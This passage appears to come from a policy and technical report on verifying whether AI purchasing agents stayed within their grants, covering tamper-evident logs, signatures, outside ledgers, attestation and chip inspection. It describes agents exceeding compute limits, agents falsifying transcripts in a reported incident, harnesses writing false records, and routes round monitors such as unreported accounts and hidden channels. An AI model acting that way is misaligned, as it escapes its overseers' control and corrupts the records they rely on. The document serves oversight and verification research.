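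There is better test data on blockchain-based logs for AI agents than on other kinds. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder that chains an agent's actions, groups them in batches into Merkle trees, and puts each batch's root on a blockchain. Each root also covers the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. They tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions and measured how often each version of the recorder detected it.

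| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The tree caught these changes because the recorder had already stored the original hashes for the batch. A developer that controls its own records could recalculate all the stored hashes, in effect forking the log, so the last row is the most relevant to it. In that case, neither the chain nor the tree revealed changes until an outsider held the root.

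The recorder was fast, taking about 48 microseconds to record a typical event, compared with 20 for a plain log. It used 512 bytes instead of 272. Bindschaedler and colleagues also made 100 test transactions to estimate the cost of recording 100,000 events, at one per second, on the main Ethereum blockchain and on a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Events per batch | Longest time before a batch closes | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
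|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

At the same prices, hourly checkpoints throughout March would cost about $5,100 on Ethereum and less than $2 on the cheaper network. A frontier developer could afford either, though the fees would change with market prices. The team ran each tampering test only once, on attacks it had designed itself. It measured only the blockchain version, and its comparison with timestamping authorities and transparency logs is based on reasoning alone.

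Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for a blockchain mainly when the two sides have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. States that sign a halt agreement can choose whom to trust in the treaty, so that argument is weaker for them, and a group of witnesses would probably suit them better. A blockchain could still serve as a backup if relations broke down and witnesses stopped signing.

The developer could still deliberately delay sending a root, which would give it longer to alter recent entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that someone has to monitor how regularly roots arrive. The agreement could set a fixed schedule for sending them and treat an unexplained missing checkpoint as a breach of the record-keeping rules. A root also can't restore lost entries, so the developer would need to keep encrypted copies somewhere outside its control. None of these arrangements would reveal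 an event that never entered the log.

### Keeping old signatures convincing

A dispute may arise long after a checkpoint, receipt or grant was signed, and by then its signature may be forgeable. RSA, a widely used signature system, is secure only if it is hard to split a very large number into its two prime factors. In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) used a desktop computer to factor a 512-bit key that belonged to a certificate authority and came with the Netscape browser in 1999. Anyone who did the same could now sign a certificate, date it 1999, and have it verify.

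Larger keys last longer, but researchers and their AI models are reducing the computing needed to attack them. In September 2026, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* reported an attack that is practical against 1,024-bit keys. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, two Google DeepMind agents then repeated the attack and reduced the computing needed to forge one signature from the equivalent of 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, and the calculation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores.

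The attacker must get the signing system to answer about four billion chosen requests. A key that signs a few grants a month would never produce that many signatures. A timestamping service might, because it signs for anyone who asks. At 1,000 requests a second, the attack would take about 46 days. The service can protect itself by having its signing device compute the hash of each message, since Antipov notes that the attack as described then fails.

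DeepMind's other result could matter more for old archives because it requires no contact with the signing system. It would cut the work of factoring each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30, after a large shared preparation that takes roughly as much work as breaking one key. Nobody has run the method. Neither result threatens current practice, and *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. NIST no longer allows new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still permits verification of old ones. A halt agreement should accept such a signature only with separate evidence that it existed before forgery became practical.

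Before Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses in December, they told the US government about them and consulted it on what to disclose and when. If a halt agreement between the United States and China had relied on one of the affected algorithms, the United States could have known that the agreement's signatures were vulnerable while China went on trusting them. Requiring two signatures on every grant and checkpoint, from systems based on different mathematics, would reduce this risk, because a forger would have to break both systems.

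Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US government requires its most important systems to use post-quantum signatures by 2031, and that the National Security Agency suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that can't yet change.

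The newer systems may weaken too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. Anthropic later published results on structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of NIST's new standards. According to Matishak and Martin, the company said these results have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence" in such lattices. SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends only on hash functions, is therefore a sensible choice for a second signature.

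Its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes in the version NIST published in 2024, compared with 64 bytes for a common older type. Signing a million log entries separately would add almost 8 gigabytes. Signing one root every hour in March would add less than 6 megabytes, and each signature would cover every entry in the log up to that point.

Changing algorithms protects new records but does nothing for old ones. The developer can protect those by *re-timestamping* them while the old signatures are still secure:

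1. It collects each old record with its signature, its receipts, and evidence that the signing key belonged to the right party at the time.
2. It puts them all into a new Merkle tree.
3. The witnesses date the root and sign it with the newer algorithms.

Suppose the developer does this in January 2027 and someone breaks the old algorithm in 2029. A forger could then produce a grant that appears to date from March 2026, but couldn't add it to the tree from January 2027. The genuine grant is in that tree, so a verifying state can still rely on it. The developer would have to repeat the process before the newer signatures weakened. If the hash function began to weaken, the developer would need to rebuild the tree from the original records with a stronger function, because hashing the old root again would not be enough.

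The verifying state also depends less on old signatures if it kept its own copies of the checkpoints, because it knows what it received and when, and needs the signatures mainly to convince others. Re-timestamping on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, would be safer than waiting for news that the cryptography has been broken, since a government that learns this early has reason to keep it secret.

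## Finding acquisitions the records leave out

Checkpoints, witnesses and strong signatures protect only the entries someone has written. The verifying state can confirm that nobody has changed the March log's eight entries since the last checkpoint, but the third rental is missing. The log has *integrity* because its entries are unaltered, but it lacks *completeness* because it doesn't record every relevant event. An unaltered log can also contain false entries, because a hash chain protects an invented entry just as well as a true one.

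### How an intact log loses entries

A crash can remove log entries without any tampering. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls and writes each decision into a hash chain. In one configuration, the database confirmed each entry slightly before saving it to disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs, and the log lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out. Every chain still verified, because the crashes removed only the newest entries and left the remaining links intact. A checkpoint would have revealed the loss only if it covered those entries and had been sent outside the company before the crash.

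A safer configuration saves each decision to disk before the service answers. Shaw ran it 70 times and, in most runs, crashed, froze or disconnected part of the system. Across 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision the service had returned.

A purchasing agent's harness could follow the same rule and log each order before sending it. A crash might then leave an entry for a rental that never happened, but it could no longer explain why the March rental has no entry. Investigators would suspect instead that the order had bypassed the harness or that someone had removed the entry. The rule would hardly slow the agent down, since Shaw's system typically handled 58 decisions a second for one customer on a laptop. But Shaw assumes that the operator is honest and that every tool call goes through the service.

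Agents can also falsify records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents in a July 2026 hacking incident at OpenAI had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They also found that a small fraction of the related activity was missing from their data.

### Why the log alone cannot support the claim

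Zhao proves that the agent's log, however carefully kept, cannot make up for a missing outside record. The proof works by comparing two possible histories of March.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the agent rented** | 120 and 80 accelerators | 120, 80 and 60 accelerators |
| **Most held at once** | 200 | 260 |
| **"The agent stayed within its grant"** | True | False |
| **Agent's log** | Two rentals | Two rentals |
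| **Provider's bill** | Two rentals | Three rentals |

An auditor who reads only the log sees the same thing in both histories and has to give the same verdict. Let *R*(*h*) be the records the auditor can read if history *h* took place, and let *V* be the rule that turns records into a verdict. Then

if *R*(*h*₁) = *R*(*h*₂), then *V*(*R*(*h*₁)) = *V*(*R*(*h*₂)).

The claim is true in *h*₁ and false in *h*₂, so "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of them. Zhao calls a rule *sound* if it never gives either verdict wrongly, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" here.

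The same argument applies to larger sets of records. Suppose the claim is true of some history, and we add one ungranted rental that the developer leaves out of its log. If no outside party's records change either, the auditor sees the same records in both cases, so a sound rule cannot return "supported" in either. Negotiators can therefore test any proposed set of records by checking whether a breach could happen without changing a record written by someone outside the developer's control. If it could, those records can never support the claim. The provider's bill fails this test when the claim covers every provider, because a rental from another provider would not appear on it.

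Checkpoints don't change this. Seven honest witnesses would sign the same root in both histories, because the log's entries are the same.

Approvals have a similar weakness. Suppose an outside server records that an employee approved a rental but not how many accelerators it was for. The record would look the same whether the employee had approved 20 or 200, so it cannot show which number was approved. The March grant avoids this because its hash covers the limit.

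### Why one exception is enough

A claim is much easier to refute than to support because of its logical form. Let *A* be the set of all the agent's rentals and *G* the set of all its grants. The claim is that

for every *a* in *A*, there is a *g* in *G* that covers *a*.

To refute the claim that every rental was authorized, an auditor needs one rental that no grant covers. The auditor must see every grant to be sure that none covers it, but does not need to know about every rental. To support the claim, the auditor must know about every rental and find a valid grant for each.

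| Verdict | Rentals the auditor must know about | Grants the auditor must see |
|---|---|---|
| **Contradicted** | One that no grant covers | All of them |
| **Supported** | All of them | A valid one for each rental |

The auditor checks the limit of 200 accelerators the same way, but adds up rentals that overlap in time. If the known overlapping rentals total 260, they already exceed the limit, and finding more could only raise the total.

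These proofs rest on two assumptions. Zhao assumes that the developer may leave actions out of its log but never invents them. Without this assumption, the log would be even less useful because more possible histories would be consistent with it. A log entry could no longer prove a breach by itself, since an intruder who wanted to halt the developer's training might have planted it. Zhao also assumes that outside parties record events accurately and that the developer cannot alter their records. This second assumption is harder to accept between rival states if the outside party answers to the host government.

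### Harnesses that write false records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real logs are wrong and how well an outside record exposes the errors, neither of which the proofs show. It began with a survey of the source code of sixteen frameworks for running agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Only three kept an append-only log suitable for auditing, and one of those added a checksum that it computed itself. A language model read the code and had to quote the lines behind each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. The survey left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, so it does not cover the harnesses that AI companies use only internally.

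Dai and colleagues then modified a coding harness called aider so that it wrote false records and protected them with its own hash chain. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, which reported that every test had passed. All 28 records passed hash-chain verification.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced investigator, or an AI model, would spot a false record by reading it closely, as a verifying state might hope. They had five harnesses attempt fourteen programming tasks, twice each, for at most seven minutes, which produced 140 records. Eight tasks recreated failures from real companies, and six came from a standard collection of software bugs.

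From these they made 115 altered copies, each with one entry removed, rewritten or invented. They kept improving the script that made the changes until a model that saw both versions side by side could barely do better than guessing. Readers then saw either an original or an altered copy and had to judge which it was.

| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
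| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine records. Even Claude's low rate of false alarms would be a problem if false records were rare. If ten of 1,000 records were false, Claude would, at the same rates, flag about five of the false ones and 50 of the genuine ones.

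The models were good at naming the software fault the agent had been working on, doing so in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated the strength of their evidence. Each model had to support its answers with quotations and say which quotations rested on more than the agent's own words. The share they said did so was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than was justified. A government that used an AI model to review a developer's logs could therefore receive a correct account of most events along with unjustified confidence in the rest.

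### What an outside ledger caught

A *second writer* is a party outside the control of the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the agent's actions. Dai and colleagues built one into the agents' sandbox. A proxy between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and a monitor logged every process that started and every file that changed. Together these records formed a ledger that the harness could not write to.

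Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. The harness had left out any message that appeared only in the ledger, and had invented or rewritten any message that appeared only in the record.

For the main test, they ran three of the harnesses 84 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They fixed the comparison rules before the first run, so the results could not influence the rules.

| | Reported |
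|---|---|
| Invented entries | 19 of 19 |
| Rewritten entries | 16 of 17 |
| Removed entries | 29 of 30 |
| **All alterations** | **64 of 66** |
| **False alarms on clean records** | **0 of 84** |

In the rewritten entry that escaped detection, someone had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last output of a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, so it never passed through the proxy. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the team also compared clean records with the ledger from a different run, and the software flagged all of those records.

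They later tested the other two harnesses under the same rules. The software found 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms on 56 clean records. Although there were no false alarms in 140 clean records, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2%, assuming the runs are independent. At that rate, an agent with 1,000 sessions a month might produce about 20 false alarms a month, so a mismatch should be investigated before it can stop anyone's training.

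An earlier test shows why the rules need careful preparation. The software found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions the team had listed beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these were harmless final outputs, like the one that escaped in the main test. Harnesses behave differently from one another, and a software update could change how one behaves, so the parties to an agreement would have to retest the rules after each update.

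The team also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would get past them. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the software only checked whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A revised rule, which generally lets each ledger entry support only one entry in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round. An auditor who compares rentals with a bill needs the same rule, or a developer could use one genuine charge to account for two log entries.

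In the hardest case, the harness falsely reported, both to the model and in the record, that a failed test had passed. The proxy then copied the false report into the ledger. But the monitor had logged the test program's exit code, which exposed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred. Similarly, a harness could report to a purchasing agent that its order had failed when the provider had filled it. The agent's messages and the log would agree, and only the provider's record would show the rental.

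### Calls that an ordinary harness lost

The ledger also exposed missing entries that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the team ran unmodified, did not record 37 of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 sent it, affecting 19 of its 28 runs. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls in one reply, and in 14 it had included a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. The harness rejected these calls and prompted the model to try again, but recorded neither the calls nor the rejections. The team could not explain the other two missing entries.

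The refused calls never took effect, so similar gaps in a purchasing agent's log would hide failed attempts to rent, not completed rentals. Failed attempts still matter to an investigator, because an agent that tried ten times to exceed its limit before succeeding would be more worrying than one that tried once.

### What the experiment leaves open

None of the agents in *Hearsay* bought or rented anything, and no run lasted more than seven minutes. A purchasing agent that works for a month would give the harness more chances to lose entries, and some of its actions would take place on other companies' computers, where a monitor in the sandbox could not detect them.

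The larger gap is that Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the sandbox is honest, since the operator could rewrite the whole ledger. As a check, they asked the company that supplied the model for its own copies of all 708 calls in the main test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. A frontier developer that runs its own model could not offer this check, because it would own the harness, operate the sandbox and supply the model. Its staff could use the ledger to detect a faulty harness, but a foreign government would need records from someone else.

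### Second writers for each kind of acquisition

Other suppliers can keep independent records just as a cloud provider does, but each kind misses something.

| Acquisition | Possible second writer | What its record misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing power** | Cloud provider, through its bills | Rentals from other providers, the developer's own machines, and computers the agent has broken into |
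| **Money** | Bank or payment network | Cryptocurrency, and transfers between users of the same platform |
| **Accounts** | The service where the agent opens the account | Accounts at other services, or in someone else's name |
| **Credentials** | Identity server that issues them | Passwords the agent finds in a file, and credentials someone forges with a stolen key |
| **Access** | Network gateway that carries the agent's traffic | Connections by another route, and what happens inside encrypted ones |

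Some of these records overlap. An agent that opens a paid account with a web host leaves a record with both the host and the payment company, so an auditor can check one against the other. A free account leaves a record only with the host.

If the agent can reach the internet only through a gateway that an outside party runs, an auditor can also use the gateway's log to find every provider the agent contacted and ask each one for a bill. Dai and colleagues enforced a similar restriction, and no connection bypassed their proxy in any of the 84 runs. An agent might still persuade a person to rent computers for it, or use another online service that does so.

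The gateway also has to carry every agent's traffic, which is hard to achieve inside a large AI company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an exercise for the evaluation group METR, found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring as of 21 July 2026. Changes to the monitoring were in progress at the time.

Zhao recommends that organisations name a second writer for each kind of consequential action and routinely compare that writer's records with the agent's log. The second writer should keep only the details that the decision rule needs. For a rental, these are the account, the number of accelerators, the start and end times, the price and the signed order. The provider would not have to reveal what the machines were running, which should make the developer and its government more willing to cooperate.

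### Matching the log against the bill

An auditor can now compare the two records of the March rentals.

| Rental | Agent's log | Provider's bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 accelerators for 40 hours | $12,000 | $12,000 | Match |
| 80 accelerators for 40 hours | $8,000 | $8,000 | Match |
| 60 accelerators for 50 hours | No entry | $7,500 | On the bill only |
| **Total** | **$20,000** | **$27,500** | **$7,500 missing from the log** |

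The auditor has to check the log and the bill against each other in both directions. Looking up each log entry on the bill shows that both logged rentals took place. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor also has to look up each charge in the log, and at least one charge has no entry there.

Comparing only the totals would be quicker but easy to defeat. Suppose the developer added a false log entry for a rental of 60 accelerators on 10 March, also for 50 hours and $7,500. The logged and charged totals would both be $27,500, and the log would show a peak of only 200 accelerators because the first two rentals had ended by then. Matching each rental by its start time would reveal a charge on 5 March with no log entry and a log entry on 10 March with no charge.

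Some discrepancies will have innocent causes. The provider may round a rental up to the next hour, or split a rental that runs past midnight on 31 March across two bills. The parties should agree in advance on how far times and prices may differ. A log entry without a matching charge may record an order that never went through. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests received no answer although the service had recorded a decision on them, and another 4,548 decisions arrived too late for the agent's software to use. The harness should log the provider's reply as well as the order, so that an auditor can tell a failed order from an invented one.

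An auditor can make the comparison before the bill arrives. If the provider reported usage at midnight each day, the auditor could find the third rental 14 hours after it began, with 36 hours left. The developer could then shut it down and save $5,400 of the $7,500.

### Tying the third rental to the agent

If the agent shares its account with engineers, the auditor can't tell from the bill alone whether the agent stayed within its grant.

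| Evidence | What it establishes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | The agent made at least two rentals, within the limit | Undecidable |
| Log and bill | Someone made a third rental | Undecidable |
| Log, bill and an order signed with the agent's key | The agent made the third rental, unless someone else used its key | Undecidable: another grant might cover it |
| All of these and a complete list of grants | The agent held 260 accelerators, and no grant allowed more than 200 | Contradicted |

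The signed order is the best way to identify the agent, if the cloud provider kept a copy. A gateway log showing that the agent connected to the provider at 10:00 on 5 March could also help, but it is weaker evidence because the agent might have connected only to check its other two rentals while an engineer placed the order.

The verifying state can check its own list of registered grants to rule out another grant. If the list had a gap on the morning of 5 March, a grant for 260 might have arrived then, and the verdict would stay undecidable unless the developer's receipts showed whether one had.

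If the provider kept no signed orders and the gateway kept no log, nobody could determine who made the third rental. The agreement could still penalise the developer for letting its agent share an account, because sharing it made the renter impossible to identify.

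## Checking the recording system of a foreign developer

So far, someone outside the developer has always kept an honest record. The cloud provider billed for all three rentals, and its bill showed that the agent's log was missing one. Suppose instead that the developer, the provider and the host state work together to hide the third rental. The provider deletes the $7,500 charge, the developer leaves the agent's log unchanged, and the host state's inspectors certify that the two records agree. An auditor who compares the bill with the log now finds the same two rentals in each.

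Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their auditing architecture does not solve collusion across all roles. They also exclude the simpler case of an outside service that refuses to record what happened on its own system. They would guard against a corrupt log service by registering each record with several services and checking that the copies agree, but this doesn't help if every service receives the same false record.

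If the provider is part of the conspiracy, every record could be the same whether the agent made two rentals or three. By Zhao's proof, a sound decision rule would then have to return "undecidable", however many records the developer handed over.

### Which safeguards still work

| Safeguard | If the developer, provider and host state collude |
|---|---|
| **Grants and notices registered with the verifying state** | Still work: nobody can backdate them |
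| **Checkpoints held abroad** | Prevent later changes, but not entries that were false from the start |
| **Group of witnesses** | Still works if enough witnesses are outside the host state's control |
| **Order signed with the agent's key** | Fails: the developer and provider can both delete it |
| **Provider's bill** | Fails, unless the provider committed to it early |
| **Host state's inspections** | Fail |

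The safeguards that still work force the conspirators to falsify records before a deadline. In the March example, the developer learns of the third rental from an invoice on 9 March. Suppose the provider's billing system automatically sends the verifying state a hash of its usage record every midnight. The record for 5 March includes the 60 accelerators, so the verifying state received its hash days before anyone had a reason to falsify the record. The provider can still delete the charge, but then it has no record that matches the hash. It could claim to have lost the original, so the agreement should penalise lost records.

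To beat the deadline, the conspirators would have to prepare in advance. They could install software that removes any rental above the limit from the usage record, but the software would have to detect the breach as it happened. A developer that can detect the breach then can also refuse the order. A developer might still use such software because it wants the agent to exceed its grant. In that case the operator knows about the acquisition, and the halt trigger as written doesn't apply.

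An easier trick would be to give the agent an account that the billing system never reports. The nightly hashes would then reveal nothing.

Records held outside the developer's country are harder to falsify. If the agent rents from a provider in the verifying state, that state's government can demand the bill from the provider. An agent acting without its operator's knowledge has no particular reason to stay within one country, so each government could ask its own banks and cloud companies to watch for keys registered to foreign agents, although this would miss anything the agent obtained in the developer's own country.

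### How attestation works

The verifying state could try to check the software that writes the records. It might read the harness's code and approve a version that logs every order before sending it. Attestation is then meant to show that the developer is running that version.

1. The chip's manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before it runs and keeps the hashes where the software can't change them.
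3. The verifying state sends the server a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes.
5. The state checks the signature and certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved.

The random number stops the developer from replaying an old report. If everything matches, and nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the chip, the approved harness started on a genuine chip. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat attestation as evidence that a record is authentic and a transparency log as evidence that the record existed at a certain time, and they allow a record to carry both.

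Attestation doesn't show that the harness received true information. A colluding provider could reply that it had refused the order for 60 accelerators, then supply them anyway. The approved harness would log a refusal, and every signature would be valid.

An attestation report covers only the machine that produced it. The developer could run a second copy of the agent on an ordinary server with a different harness and never request a report from that server. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest noting in a record when attestation is missing, but the auditor would receive no records from the second server. The verifying state would first need to know about every machine that could run the agent.

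### When the other side has the hardware

Attestation is most useful against someone who can reach a server only over a network. Researchers with physical access have broken secure hardware already in commercial use, and a host state has as much access as it wants. It can take a server to a laboratory, or practise for months on an identical one. Someone who extracts a chip's private key can sign a false report that the server is running the approved harness.

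According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the protection that the maker of the H100, a widely used AI chip, claims for it does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* likewise warns that current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key. The warning is about chips that report their own location, but a stolen key would also make a chip's report about its software unreliable.

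A government may also suspect that a rival had the manufacturer build a weakness into the chip, and it would struggle to rule this out. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the same institute, describes research in which a hidden flaw changed neither a chip's layout nor its number of components, and even an electron microscope could hardly detect it. Cankaya adds that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

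These objections matter less to customers and to companies worried about their own staff. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, reports that proving which version of a model is running appears commercially useful and feasible with current methods. The March credential includes a hash of the agent's model, so such a proof could show that the developer hadn't replaced the model. Attestation between rival states, though, needs guards and inspectors around the machines.

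### Checking the chips instead of the log

Accelerators use electricity, occupy space and exchange data regardless of what is on the bill. Several proposals would have states check these physical traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent "layers" of verification. The last column of the table below applies them to the third rental.

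| Layer | How it would work | Their assessment | What it might show about the third rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Features built into AI chips** | Chips log traces of their own activity | Technical problems unsolved; insecure chips may need replacing | What the 60 accelerators ran |
| **Network taps** | Devices vetted by both sides copy data passing between chips | Some versions fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware | What the 60 accelerators ran |
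| **Analog sensors** | Power meters and similar devices test whether declared work adds up | Fit existing chips; technical problems unsolved | That the machines did undeclared work |
| **Whistleblowers** | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear | Who ordered it, and who knew |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear | Who ordered it, and who knew |
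| **National intelligence** | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Possible without the other side's consent; hard for third parties to check | The order or the payment, if an agency intercepts it |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one of these layers could verify compliance by itself if fully built. But they expect states to be able to evade the three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

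The report covers rules on large-scale computing, in which thousands of AI chips run for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for 60 days would use 2.88 million accelerator-hours. The third rental used 3,000 accelerator-hours, about a thousandth as much. A system that reliably detected secret training runs could therefore miss that rental.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called *compute accounting*. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, outsiders verify the register, and the data centre then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose the provider has 1,000 accelerators, or 744,000 accelerator-hours in March. If it leaves the third rental out of the register, 3,000 hours are missing, or 0.4% of the total. Sensors with a 1% error could not distinguish that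 from noise. The provider could also list the hours under another customer's name, and the total would still be correct. Chips do the same work whoever pays for it, so inspecting them can't show whether the agent had permission.

Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research before they could be used. They are more hopeful about physical access, which can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, and MIRI says this could begin almost immediately. Counting chips would help detect newly acquired hardware, but not a new bank account or a stolen password. If a developer declared 10,000 accelerators and inspectors found 10,060, someone would have to explain the extra 60.

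Some of the other proposed mechanisms would limit what an agent could do with computing power it had acquired. For example, states could restrict how much data flows in and out of a group of 128 chips, leaving enough for text but not for large-scale training. The chips could still run more copies of the agent, which might be why an agent would acquire computers without permission.

### A design without shared trust in chips

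Cankaya starts from this section's assumption that a government and all its domestic companies may be cooperating to deceive another government. The verifying state may be equally hostile and want to steal the developer's models. Cankaya therefore advises researchers to stop trying to build processors that both states trust. The proposed system relies on each state's own equipment, with simple optical parts controlling what information reaches each machine.

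Suppose the developer runs its agent's model in a monitored group of servers.

1. Network taps on the cable into the group copy all traffic, including the agent's messages.
2. The taps hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifying state. The developer sees the same hashes and can check that the taps send nothing else.
3. The developer keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it exactly.
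4. Later, the verifying state picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data.
5. The data goes into a sealed *auditing environment* inside the developer's data centre. It contains at least three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the developer, the verifying state and a third party.
6. Each set checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the model and screens the result against the agreed rules. The environment releases a verdict only if all of them agree.

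The signals travel as light through joined glass fibres that split one stream into two. Inspectors from either side can examine this splitter under a microscope, because it contains no electronics in which something could be hidden.

Re-running a model can produce slightly different numbers on different machines. According to Cankaya, the developer can prevent this by recording the hardware, software, exact model and arrangement of chips, along with the number of requests processed together at each step. Only the number of requests changes while the model is in use. If the results still differ, the cause may be cheating or an innocent fault, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

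#### Could it detect an acquisition?

Cankaya's sample rules mostly concern which models a developer runs and what people use them for, but the taps could also provide good evidence of acquisitions, because an agent has to produce a message to order 60 accelerators. A tap does much the same job as Dai and colleagues' proxy, but the verifying state holds the hashes, so the developer can't rewrite what the tap captured. The method would work equally well for orders of computing power, payments and requests for passwords.

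Random sampling is the wrong way to look for them, however. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifying state checks *n* at random, its chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| False records | Chance that 3,000 random checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% |

Sampling works well against a developer that cheats often, as it would have to for secret training, but it would almost certainly miss a single order for 60 accelerators among a million messages. Cankaya relies on a theory of deterrence in which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the gain. With a 0.3% chance of detection, the loss would have to be more than 330 times the gain to deter cheating.

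To check acquisitions, the auditing environment should instead search all of the purchasing agent's messages for orders. Reading the messages should take much less compute than re-running the model that wrote them, and the auditors could re-run a random sample to confirm that the messages are genuine.

The taps also have to catch everything that leaves the servers. A cheating developer might send data past them by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That limit would seriously hamper secret use of the chips, but an order could still get through because it contains so little data. At 100 bits per second, a 500-character order for accelerators would take 40 seconds to send.

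Even without leaks, the taps would show the agent's requests and the harness's replies, but not necessarily what the provider supplied. They would also miss copies of the agent on unmonitored machines.

Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, using existing parts, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. The proposal is still a working draft. Nobody has built the tap's traffic filter in the fixed hardware that a treaty would probably require, and it is still unclear how to install and power the equipment securely. Guards or cameras would have to watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, so the host state would have to accept a lasting foreign presence.

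### The pilots of 2026

Two companies are testing parts of these systems on real hardware. One of them, the engineering firm Amodo, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips fitted with network taps. It uses DiFR, a method for checking a model's output even when re-running the model gives slightly different numbers. Amodo is also working on hashing network traffic, measuring power use and proving that someone has wiped a computer's memory. A memory wipe could help inspectors rule out a hidden program.

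Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded *red team* tries to defeat the system and publishes its results, including failures. Because the red team also has technical authority over the test plan, this testing is closer to what a verifying state needs than a demonstration by the builder.

Amodo gives three examples of claims that such systems might verify: that certain chips run models but don't train them, that a particular tested model is in use, and that training follows agreed code and data. None of these covers what an agent has bought or was allowed to buy. Amodo says that some of its tools suit several claims and others only one, and it asks governments and companies which claims matter most to them. They could ask for a test in which a red team tries to hide an agent's order from the network taps,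 and Lucid's arrangement would suit that test well.

The pilots have some industry support. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### What an inspector has to see

A developer will resist any inspection that could expose its models or research to a rival. How much an inspector needs to see depends on the claim being checked.

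| What the inspector is checking | What the inspector needs | What the developer could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| **One rental** | Grant, order, number of accelerators, times and account | The work done on them |
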